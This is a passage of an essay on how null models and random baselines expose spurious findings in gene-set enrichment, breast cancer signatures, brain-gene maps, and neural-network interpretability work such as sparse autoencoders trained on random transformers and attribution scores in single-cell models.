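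Thirty-four percent of random lists of 50 genes from the X chromosome also had at least one significant category. The software corrected separately for each source of annotations, which may be enough to explain this, because eight independent sources with a 5% error rate each would give about 34%. The rise from 34% to 77% must come from how the scan chooses genes. Its candidates clump together along the chromosome, so they aren't independent draws. Pavlidis and colleagues also tried a statistic that spread the candidates more evenly, and 83 of the datasets had a match. They attributed this to long genes, which are a bigger target for evenly spread points and are more common in some categories than in others.

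They then took the three top-scoring genes from the first simulated dataset, searched the literature as if the result were real, and found a plausible but false story for each gene. One gene responds to light and is less active during starvation, so it could have mattered to flies that moved from Africa to Europe. Another interacts with two genes that earlier studies had reported as under selection. The third seems to be involved in immunity.

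Pavlidis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to make this point. A sensible story supports selection only if such stories are harder to find without selection, and nobody had checked whether they were. As they put it, no null hypothesis exists for what "makes sense". Their experiment comes close to supplying one for the enrichment results, since a geneticist can run neutral simulations through the whole pipeline and see whether the real genome produces more matches. The stories are harder to test this way, though someone could ask biologists to explain real and simulated lists without telling them which are which.

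Anything besides meaning that helps a gene into a feature's top 20 can bias an interpretability pipeline, much as gene length biases enrichment analysis. Kendiukhov ranked genes by a feature's average activation on them. Averages over fewer cells are noisier, so unless a study sets a minimum number of cells, genes expressed in few cells will reach the top by luck more often than common ones. These genes are often specific to particular cell types, and they are the kind of genes that categories group together.

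### Laughter and breast cancer

Cancer researchers often find a set of genes, called a signature, that marks a process in the laboratory, such as wound healing. They then show that the signature predicts how long patients survive, and conclude that the process matters in human cancer.

*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this reasoning on 295 breast cancer patients. It started with three signatures that had no apparent connection with cancer: one from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from skin cells in different parts of the body, and one from the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat. All three significantly predicted survival.

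Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than random gene sets of the same size (1,000 sets per signature), and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes significantly predicted survival (p < 0.05).

Most of this comes from how fast the tumour's cells are dividing, which has long been known to predict survival. Venet and colleagues measured the rate of division with an index of the 131 genes whose activity most closely follows that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA, across normal tissues. In the tumours, 58% of all genes were significantly correlated with this index, so a large random set will almost always contain many of them. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature doesn't solve the problem, because many other genes are also correlated with the index.

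The usual survival test is self-contained, meaning it only checks whether a signature has any association with survival. In breast cancer, nearly every large set of genes has one. Venet and colleagues therefore propose a competitive test, which requires a signature to do better than random sets of the same size. They also propose adjusting each gene's activity for the cell-division index. When they did this, most signatures lost nearly all of their association with survival. The associations remained intact when they shuffled the index among patients before adjusting, so the adjustment wasn't simply damaging the data.

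The comparison with random sets is probably still too easy a test for some signatures. The genes in a real signature tend to rise and fall together, and correlated sets give more extreme results than sets of unrelated genes, as in Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation. Some signatures may have outperformed the random sets for this reason.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, written in defence of one such signature, objects that the three unrelated signatures were weak predictors and that Venet and colleagues counted associations with either better or worse survival, whereas a real signature should predict one in particular. It estimates that requiring the right direction would halve the number of chance associations, and halve it again for signatures that include both more active and less active genes. The criticism is fair, but many chance associations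 would remain. In one of Venet and colleagues' tests, 77% of random signatures predicted survival, and a quarter of that is 19%.

The same reply says that a genuine signature should work in several independent groups of patients, and that Venet and colleagues tested the three unrelated signatures in only one. Testing in new patients is a good way to catch flukes, but it can't rule out an association with cell division, because that association will recur in the next group. When Venet and colleagues repeated their comparison of published and random signatures in another group of patients, only about 30% of the published signatures did better than 95% of the random ones, compared with 40% in the first group.

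Single-cell models probably have the same confounder. The top genes of Kendiukhov's cell-division feature include MKI67 and TOP2A, which are both in Venet and colleagues' index. If a dataset contains dividing cells, cell division will account for much of the variation between cells, and almost any pattern-finding method should detect it. A match with "cell cycle" is then likely to be correct, but it provides little information about the network or the SAE. To find out whether a study's other matches add anything, researchers could remove the effect of cell division from each feature's activations before computing its top genes.

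### Random maps of the brain

Neuroscientists use enrichment tests to connect brain scans with genes. They correlate a map of some property, such as how many connections each region has, with an atlas of how active each gene is in each region. They then check which categories of genes have higher correlations than random sets of genes.

Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, became suspicious because very different studies kept reporting the same gene categories. Nineteen analyses, some of mice and some of humans, had reported "chemical synaptic transmission" for properties ranging from the brain's wiring to the shrinking of the cortex in adolescence. So they generated 10,000 maps that assigned a random number to each brain region, and ran the standard analysis on each map at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%.

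They first scrambled each gene's activity across regions independently, which destroys the correlations between genes. On average, a category was then significant for 0.002% of the random maps. With the real gene data, the average rose 875-fold in mice, to 1.5%, and 582-fold in humans, to 1.0%. Each analysis tests many categories. With 5,000 categories, a 1.5% rate would produce an average of 75 false matches per map, compared with 0.1 at the 0.002% rate.

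Categories also varied widely around these averages. Many were almost never significant, while the worst were significant for 23% of the random maps in mice and 25% in humans. Neighbouring regions of a real brain tend to resemble each other, and when Fulcher and colleagues gave the random maps this property, the worst categories reached 37% in mice and 36% in humans.

The categories with the highest false-positive rates were mostly ones that a neuroscientist would hope to find. In mice, "regulation of synaptic plasticity" matched 23% of the random maps and "learning" matched 20%. Genes for brain functions are expressed in strongly coordinated patterns across the brain, so a random map that happens to resemble one gene's pattern resembles many. Fulcher and colleagues surveyed 76 published analyses and found that categories with higher false-positive rates appeared in them more often. This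 doesn't prove any particular finding wrong, as they acknowledge, but a plausible match in this field is weaker evidence than an odd one would be.

Their remedy is to randomise the map instead of the genes. For each category, they compare its correlation with the real map to its correlations with thousands of random maps. They tried this on 14 real maps of connections and cell densities. The standard test found significant categories for nine of the maps. Comparison with random maps found them for only one, and when the random maps were made so that neighbouring regions had similar values, it found none. For one type of cell in the mouse cortex, the p-value for "aerobic respiration" was 0.0000005 with the standard test, 0.01 with the first kind of random map and 0.06 with the second.

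Randomising the map isn't always stricter than the standard test. The density of inhibitory neurons in mice had eight significant categories under the standard test but 149 when compared with simple random maps. A great many genes share this map's gradient across the cortex, so even random sets of genes correlate with it, and the standard test accounts for that. None of the 149 categories remained significant in the comparison with smoother random maps.

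In an interpretability study, a feature's activations take the place of the map. The equivalent remedy is to keep the genes and their correlations, replace the activations with random ones, and recompute the top genes and their matches. If a feature from a model of brain cells matches "synaptic plasticity", the match should at least be stronger than those from random activations on the same cells.

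### How much enrichment tests can still show

Specialists disagree about how serious these problems are. Bora and colleagues call the severity of the background problem contentious, although their earlier analysis of seven datasets suggested that the wrong background could make 60% to 80% of significant results false. Simillion and colleagues found no significant effect when they used gene sets for particular diseases, probably because those sets don't describe tissues. Wijesooriya and colleagues expect less trouble with modern microarrays than with sequencing, because microarrays detect a larger share of genes. These findings are compatible because, as the example with 2,000 detected genes showed, the wrong background greatly distorts the results for some gene sets and barely affects others.

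Wijesooriya and colleagues describe an ongoing debate over whether ignoring correlations between genes is a reasonable simplification. It may be reasonable for roughly ranking pathways to look into, but not for treating a p-value of 0.00001 as proof, because the error is greatest when p-values are that small.

Bora and colleagues still consider enrichment analysis excellent for generating hypotheses, provided that separate experiments test them. They advise ranking significant results by enrichment size as well as by p-value, since large, vague categories can get tiny p-values from modest effects.

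They also found that the test works best with about 700 to 900 genes in a typical comparison of gene activity, or 5% to 9% of those detected. With only a feature's top 20 genes, a real pathway can easily fail to reach significance, so a feature without a match isn't necessarily meaningless. The matches that do appear may depend on three or four genes, and a slightly different cut-off could remove them.

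Bora and colleagues suggest avoiding the cut-off by using a method like GSEA, which ranks all the detected genes and tests whether a pathway's members cluster near the top or bottom. Kendiukhov's averages could be used to rank genes this way for Geneformer, with each feature's activation as the score. This would also solve the background problem, because only detected genes have a score. But shuffling genes to get the p-value would still treat correlated genes as independent.

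## Whether untrained networks and random features match as well

Fulcher and colleagues ran the standard analysis on maps of random numbers to measure how often brain maps match gene categories by chance. Interpretability researchers can run a similar control by training an SAE on a network with random weights, as Simon and Zou did with ESM-2, or by keeping the trained network and making part of the SAE random. In language models, both controls have produced features that score nearly as well as normal ones, and sometimes better. But many of those scores measure how well a feature fits a description that a program wrote for it afterwards, which is easier than matching a label that biologists wrote in advance.

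### How a language model scores a feature

Language has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, and an SAE for a language model may have more than 100,000 features, so researchers use a second language model to interpret them, a method called automated interpretability. The second model reads passages in which a feature is very active and writes a short description, such as "the color black". The researchers then have to check whether the description fits the feature.

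In one test, *fuzzing*, a program puts special characters around some of the tokens in a set of passages. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. In some passages the marked tokens are ones on which the feature was active, and in others they are ones on which it was inactive. A language model then reads the description and judges which passages have the right tokens marked. In a related test, *detection*, no tokens are marked, and the model judges only which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group that developed these tests, draws the activating passages from the whole range of activation strengths, because a description might fit only the strongest.

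The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Simon and Zou's test of Claude's descriptions is similar to fuzzing but stricter, because Claude had to predict how strongly each feature would respond. All these tests show whether a description predicts a feature's behaviour, but they can't show whether the feature has anything to do with what the network learned.

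### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before training, which Pythia's developers had published.

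They also needed a control that should fail, so they kept all the trained weights but fed the model new random numbers every time a token appeared. The word "black", for example, was represented by different numbers each time.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features by fuzzing and showed the results as curves. Papernotes' *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, an online summary, gives AUROCs for the largest model of 0.79 with the trained weights, 0.87 for both re-randomized versions, 0.88 for the model before training and 0.50 for the noise control. If those figures are right, features from a random network are slightly more likely to score high than features from a trained one, so a high score has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 as evidence of learning.

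Heap and colleagues report that random versions of Pythia-70m scored relatively low, and that the advantage of trained models over random ones shrank as the models grew.

The pattern held when they varied the dictionary size on Pythia-160m and when they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models. In another check, they trained deliberately poor SAEs on Pythia-1b, with dictionaries only twice as wide as the activations instead of 64 times, and four active features at a time instead of 32. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well, yet their features got similar interpretability scores. So the score was insensitive to the quality of the SAE as well as to whether the network had been trained.

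### One token or many

Heap and colleagues' examples explain much of this. In the model before training, one feature responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaching and medical simulators and in an advertisement for running shoes. In a model with random weights but trained embeddings, a feature near the end of the network responded to the fragment "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Once a description names the token, it is very easy to predict when such features will activate, but they respond to the token regardless of its meaning in context.

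To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Let *p* with subscript *t* be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, within the passages that activate it most. The entropy of these shares is:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

A feature's entropy is zero if it responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models but stayed low throughout the random models. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the noise control also had high entropy in every layer, where its features responded to no token in particular.

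Only the trained network had features that combined high entropy with a high fuzzing score. One responded to the opening fragments of surnames, such as those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, and scored 0.900. In the random networks, descriptions tended to score worse for features that responded to more tokens.

This also suggests why training might lower the average. A feature that depends on context is harder for the describing model to get right than a feature for a single token. A late feature of the trained Pythia-6.9b responded to part of the name "Procter", and all five printed examples are about Procter & Gamble. The program described it as fragments of words, often function words or prefixes, and it scored only 0.713, though a person would probably have done better.

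According to a comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others made a similar point in reply to the paper, that its results were valid but partly a product of the scoring method. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticized averages for a different reason. A plain average over features gives equal weight to a feature that is active on a tenth of all tokens and one that is active on one in a million. An SAE can therefore get a good average even if most of its activity comes from a few features that nobody can interpret.

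Heap and colleagues originally titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later changed the title to fault the scores. They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

### Why a random network has readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The simpler one is that the input already has the structure that SAEs look for, and random weights fail to destroy it. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions out of many, with strengths **z** and directions in the columns of a matrix *D*. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives:

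$$\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}\quad\Rightarrow\quad W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The multiplication changes the directions from *D* to *WD*, but the strengths stay the same, and most are still zero. An SAE that could find "lat" in the input therefore has a good chance of finding it in the output. This holds exactly only for a matrix multiplication, and real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in a small simulation with three features in two dimensions, the structure remained after those steps too.

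The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed the data through a small untrained network. They did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no such structure. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE could describe the structured data with far fewer active features than the noise. Afterward, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that random networks produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input. Word embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

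Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in Pythia. Their noise control gives some reason to favour the first as an explanation of the *scores*. A network could make any input sparser, but a reader can name a feature only if its activity is related to the text. In the control, a token's embedding changed each time the token appeared. This removed the relation to the text, and the descriptions did no better than guessing, even though the trained weights were intact.

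### Chess and one-layer networks

Earlier studies with random weights found that training made a clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that read chess games as text. Heap and colleagues report that these SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained networks than from random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that automated interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The random transformer had features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the researchers could make little sense of most of its other features.

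The one-layer result fits what Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. They suggest that language is a special case, unlike chess, because many of its concepts are rare and closely linked to particular words. The word "serendipitous", for example, is rare in text and is also a concept in its own right. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare, so there is no special reason to expect an SAE that picks out rare events to find it in a random network.

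Another, simpler reason may be that random weights are very unlikely to keep track of the board. The move "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, but whether the knight is still there twenty moves later depends on every move since, so a network has to track the board to represent its position. The same reasoning applies to Simon and Zou's scrambled ESM-2, which had features for glycine but none for zinc fingers. In both cases the researchers also chose the labels in advance. If they had let a language model describe what each feature did, the glycine features would have scored very well.

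### Synthetic data with known features

Random weights can show whether a feature depends on training, but not whether the SAE has identified the right feature in a trained network. Testing that requires knowing the true features in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE a dictionary of 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, matching the true values, which aren't known for a real network.

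In the more realistic version of the data, some directions were active thousands of times as often as others. They tried four popular kinds of SAE, which differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The exception was TopK, which recovered 43%. (Kendiukhov's SAE, with its 32 active features per input, is of this kind.)

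An SAE can miss nine tenths of the features and still fit this well because the few it recovers can account for much of the activity. All four SAEs recovered the most frequent directions almost exclusively. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.0003% to 6%, so the most frequent 8% of directions account for about 55% of all the activity, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. If the recovered directions are the most frequent ones, TopK recovered those behind nearly all the activity, while the other three recovered those behind about half of it and reconstructed the rest with combinations that correspond to nothing in the data.

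Frequency is only part of the explanation. When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies its limit across a batch of inputs rather than to each one, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a looser limit leaves more room for alternative solutions. On another synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the ground truth.

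The artificial data may still be a poor guide to language models. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses a real network as the reference, a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. The model's design forces its neurons to specialise, so they can serve as the known answers. The average cosine similarity to the neurons' directions was 52.6% higher for transcoders, which learn to predict a block's output from its input, than for SAEs, which only reconstruct the output. This makes it more plausible that, even in a trained network, a tool can reproduce activations well and still divide them up wrongly.

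### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. They made three handicapped SAEs, restricting either the encoder, which computes the feature strengths, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every feature keeps a random direction for good, and only the encoder learns.
- With a *frozen encoder*, each feature responds to a random pattern in the activations. The SAE learns only the threshold for being active and the directions in the decoder.
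- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They scored interpretability by detection. For *sparse probing*, they found the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured its accuracy. For *causal editing*, they replaced some of the features for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French, and the score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the language.

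The baselines' headline scores are close to the normal SAE's, at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But each comparison uses whichever baseline did best on that score. The full results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs, look rather different.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
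|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

(For the two fully frozen versions, these are the results with the starting directions that Korznikov and colleagues preferred.)

The causal editing result depends on the soft-frozen decoder. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail to move Paris but leave everything else alone. By that measure, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a very weak result. The soft-frozen decoder does as well as normal training, but it is also much less random than it sounds. If **r** is a feature's random starting direction and **f** is a useful direction at right angles to it, the rule allows:

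$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

This has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the useful direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen feature reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given direction is less than one in 10³¹⁵, and they infer that the baseline can't have learned meaningful directions. The calculation rules out close alignment but not the partial alignment that the rule permits for every feature. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, a similarity of about 0.31 was still possible, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

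Interpretability has a similar problem. Freezing the decoder doesn't make the patterns random, because the encoder determines when a feature is active, and that is what a judge sees. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest test of whether random patterns look meaningful. With BatchTopK, only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is much worse than the normal SAE, whose features averaged 0.90, but it's still a lot for untrained patterns. Some of these features had sensible descriptions.

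Sparse probing is the most convincing of the three results. The frozen encoder reached 0.64 where guessing gives 0.50, and the frozen decoder reached 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will be related to almost any broad concept. They also tried the five best features together, and the gap between normal SAEs and the best baseline was 3% to 8%.

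Across two kinds of SAE and three model layers, normal SAEs were still significantly better in most comparisons, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs of each, a comparison that isn't significant is weak evidence of a tie. In two of the three layers, even the normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, barely better than an edit that does nothing, so close scores there mean little. The benchmarks may also be too imprecise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 audit of the benchmark collection that Korznikov and colleagues used, Chanin recommends dropping two other scores. The remaining scores vary more between repeated measurements of the same SAE, and distinguish less well between SAEs, than researchers had assumed.

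### Two different controls

It is tempting to file both experiments under "SAEs fail against random baselines", but they test different claims.

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. A match that disappears in this test depended on something the network learned, but if it remains, the input and architecture are enough to produce it, as with a feature for "lat" or for glycine. The SAE may still have learned such a feature from the data.

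Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and kept the trained network. If a match disappears in this test, it depended on a well-chosen feature. If it remains, the trained network may well contain the concept, but many other directions would have matched too, so the match gives no reason to single out this feature as a unit of the network's computation. For example, a random direction can happen to separate positive reviews from negative ones.

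A match can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Simon and Zou's zinc-finger features passed the test on the network. Their control used an SAE trained in the usual way on the scrambled network, so it doesn't show how many features would have matched with a random encoder on the real ESM-2. Some single neurons also matched Swiss-Prot concepts, so some directions match without being learned by an SAE. But training may have shaped those neurons in ways that don't apply to random directions.

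Repeating the extraction with a different random seed is a milder check on the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and many reappeared in nearly all of them. This would be very surprising if the features were mostly accidents of the random starting point, so it counts against the most pessimistic reading of the frozen baselines, at least for TopK SAEs on a small model.

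The features that almost never reappeared were often sensitive to spelling or punctuation. Their automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the stable features. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. But the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't pure noise. Each run seems to have divided that region differently.

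However, a feature that reappears across seeds isn't necessarily one the network learned. The input contains the fragment "lat" whether or not the network is trained, so an SAE could presumably find a feature for it with every seed.

### Matches that survive

A randomised network is unlikely to reproduce a match if the label depends on how several parts of the input combine, as labels for zinc fingers and chess positions do. Even a long list of matches with single-token labels would be almost no evidence of training.

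Whether a match survives comparison with a randomised SAE probably depends more on how strict the score is. Suppose zinc fingers cover 1% of positions, and a random feature is active on 10% of those positions but only 2% of the others. The feature is five times as likely to be active on a zinc finger as elsewhere, and with enough data a test would find this difference highly significant. But its precision is only about 0.05 and its recall is 0.10, so its F1 is about 0.06, far below Simon and Zou's threshold of 0.5. Random directions can easily be active somewhat more often on a concept than elsewhere, but they are seldom active on most of its positions and few others.

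Random features can pass enrichment tests on single-cell models more easily, because only a few of a feature's top 20 genes need to share a pathway. In a network with random weights, a feature tied to one gene would usually fail, since one gene can't make a pathway. But if a trained Geneformer gives similar activations to genes that work together, even a random direction could rank several genes from the same pathway near the top. The match would then be biologically correct, but the SAE would have contributed very little to it.

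## Which null model is the right one

A finding can beat one null model and fail against another, because null models differ in what they remove. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) trained a single-cell model on simulated cells and scored how much its predictions depended on each input. They then checked whether the scores identified the genes that a perturbed gene directly regulates. When they used only a few of the true links, the scores clearly beat two sensible controls. But the scores matched the true network no better than they matched networks in which each gene kept its number of links but had different partners.

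### Methods that favour well-connected genes

The number of links per gene matters because some genes have many more than others. Suppose a reference lists ten regulators, each with ten targets among 100 genes, for 100 links in total. Five genes have eight regulators each, which accounts for 40 links. The other 60 links go to 60 different genes, which leaves 35 genes with no regulator.

A method that predicts the same five genes for every regulator can't distinguish one regulator from another, but it can still look eight times better than chance. If 40 of its 50 predictions are correct, its precision is 80%, compared with about 10% if each regulator's targets were ten random genes.

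The null model for this problem is *degree-preserving rewiring*, where a gene's degree is its number of links. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, describe a common procedure. A program picks two links at random and swaps their targets:

$$A\to b,\quad C\to d \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad A\to d,\quad C\to b$$

Regulators *A* and *C* still have ten targets each, and genes *b* and *d* have as many regulators as before. The program skips any swap that would duplicate a link and continues until the pairings are thoroughly scrambled. The five well-connected genes still have eight regulators each in every rewired network, so the method's precision is exactly 80% on all of them, and it does no better on the real network.

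Another method might predict two genes for each regulator, choosing only genes with a single regulator, and reach 50% precision. This score is lower, but the method would average about 10% on rewired networks, so its score is much better evidence that it detects specific links.

Degree can produce high scores on real networks too. Zietz and colleagues rewired 20 biomedical networks many times and ranked every possible pair of nodes by how often the rewired networks linked it. This ranking used no information about the original pairings but reproduced 17 of the 20 networks with an AUROC of at least 0.95. *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* similarly attributes much of the success of gene-function prediction to degree.

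Single-cell models have the same problem. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used attention between two genes to score whether one regulates the other. The AUROC against known regulatory links was 0.76, but a degree-preserving null model reached 0.69. Since guessing gives 0.5, degree could account for almost three quarters of the improvement over chance.

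### A simulated network with known wiring

Nobody knows the full regulatory network of a real cell, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated one with 128 genes. Each gene had ten regulators, chosen at random, and each link had a random strength and either raised or lowered the target's activity. Let **x** be the average activity of the genes, **A** the matrix of link strengths, **b** a constant baseline and **γ** the push that a perturbation gives to one gene. Activity changes at the rate **Ax** + **b** + **γ** and settles where that rate is zero. A perturbation therefore changes the settled activity by:

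$$\Delta\mathbf{x}=-\mathbf{A}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\gamma}$$

This is the total effect, which includes changes that reach a gene through a chain of other genes, so a gene can respond strongly without being a direct target. The direct effects are the entries of **Aγ** for the genes that the perturbed gene regulates.

They trained scGPT, a single-cell model, on 8 million unperturbed simulated cells. They then attached STATE, a network that predicts how a group of cells responds to a perturbation, and trained it on about a million cells covering perturbations of all 128 genes. The combined model distinguished perturbations well, but its exact predictions were mediocre. Its typical error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that always predicted the average perturbed cell.

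They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find out what the predictions depended on. LRP starts from the predicted activity of one gene and works backwards layer by layer, assigning each input a positive or negative share of that prediction. *Perturbation relevance* is the share assigned to the input that specifies the perturbation. *Gene relevance* is the share assigned to the perturbed gene's own activity in the unperturbed cell. The baseline was the model's predicted change in expression, which is available from the output without LRP.

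With the full wiring as the reference, gene relevance identified direct targets better on the true network than on any of 999 rewired ones (p = 0.001, the lowest value that 999 networks allow). But the advantage was modest, and gene relevance recovered neither the signs of the effects nor the total effects. Perturbation relevance did about as well as the predicted change in expression on all three measures, with a slight advantage on total effects, so attribution added little here beyond the model's output. The changes observed in the simulated cells matched the wiring much better than any score from the model, so the data contained information that the model did not capture.

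The p-value is also less impressive than "degree-preserving" suggests. Every gene in the simulation had exactly ten regulators, so there were no well-connected targets for a method to favour. Rewiring did little more than give each perturbed gene as many random targets as it had before. The same kind of null model would be harder to beat in a real network, where some genes have many regulators and others have none.

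### Strong responders and direct targets

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then imagined an analyst who knows much less. For each perturbation, the analyst looks only at the six genes that responded most in the training data and knows which of those six are direct targets. The measure was recall at 20, the share of these known targets that appear among the 20 highest-scoring genes.

The study used two controls with 100 replicates each. One replaced the known targets with random genes. The other shuffled the perturbations, so that the scores for one perturbed gene were compared with the known targets of another, which would expose a method that favours the same few genes whichever gene is perturbed. Perturbation relevance, gene relevance and the predicted change in expression all clearly beat both controls, but none did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired networks.

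This happens because all the known targets came from the six strongest responders. Suppose a score places five of the six in its top 20 but doesn't separate direct targets from the rest. Its recall will average 5/6, or 83%, whichever of the six are the true targets. For random genes, recall would be about 20/127, or 16%, and another perturbation's strongest responders will mostly be different genes, so both controls are easy to beat. But rewiring changes which of the six count as direct targets, not which genes responded, so the average recall stays at 83%.

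This also explains how gene relevance could beat the rewired networks when the full wiring was known. Direct targets tend to respond more than other genes do, so a score that loosely follows response size will find some of them among all 127 candidates. Among six strong responders, the score has to separate direct targets from genes further down the chain. The rewired networks were the same in both tests, but only the six-gene test held response strength roughly constant.

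Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used untrained models to test a different claim, that training improves the recovery of known targets. Five had entirely random weights, and five kept the pretrained scGPT but had an untrained STATE. After five rounds of training on perturbations, both kinds of relevance recovered more of the known targets than they did in the untrained models, but the predicted change in expression did not. scGPT's weights were frozen during those rounds, so the improvement over the models with a pretrained scGPT must come from STATE. By round 20, every score had higher recall than in the untrained models. LRP can apparently detect learning before it shows in the predictions, which is useful to someone training a model. But beating an untrained model doesn't establish that the trained one has learned to distinguish direct targets from other strong responders.

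### Networks built from pathways

Some researchers build known biology into a network. In P-NET, each hidden unit stands for a gene or a Reactome pathway, and two units connect only if Reactome links them. The network uses mutations and other genetic changes in prostate tumours to predict whether the cancer has spread. A program scores how important each unit was to the prediction. Because the units already have biological names, any ranking of them looks like a biological finding.

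In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) trained P-NET 51 times after shuffling the labels for whether each patient's cancer had spread. As expected, its predictions for new patients were no better than guessing. But the importance scores were similar from one run to the next. They were also on a similar scale to the scores from training on the real labels, and correlated with them at 0.48.

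Units scored higher if many other units could pass information to them, directly or through a chain, or if many of the shortest paths in the network ran through them. P-NET already adjusts its scores for the number of direct links, but this didn't remove the bias, which depends on the wider layout of the network. In another control, Esser-Skala and Fortelny made every input a perfect predictor of the label, so every gene contained the same information. Some units still consistently scored higher than others.

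They corrected the scores by subtracting those from the networks with shuffled labels. AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, remained far above zero. TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, fell below it. They also trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer. Before correction, the scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of each ranking came from the layout. After correction, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.47. (Subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations, though averaging over 51 networks should limit this.)

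The correction shows only that P-NET's high score for TP53 is poor evidence that the gene is important in prostate cancer, since the gene would have scored highly anyway. TP53 may still be important. A gene may have many connections in Reactome because it affects many processes, including the one under study.

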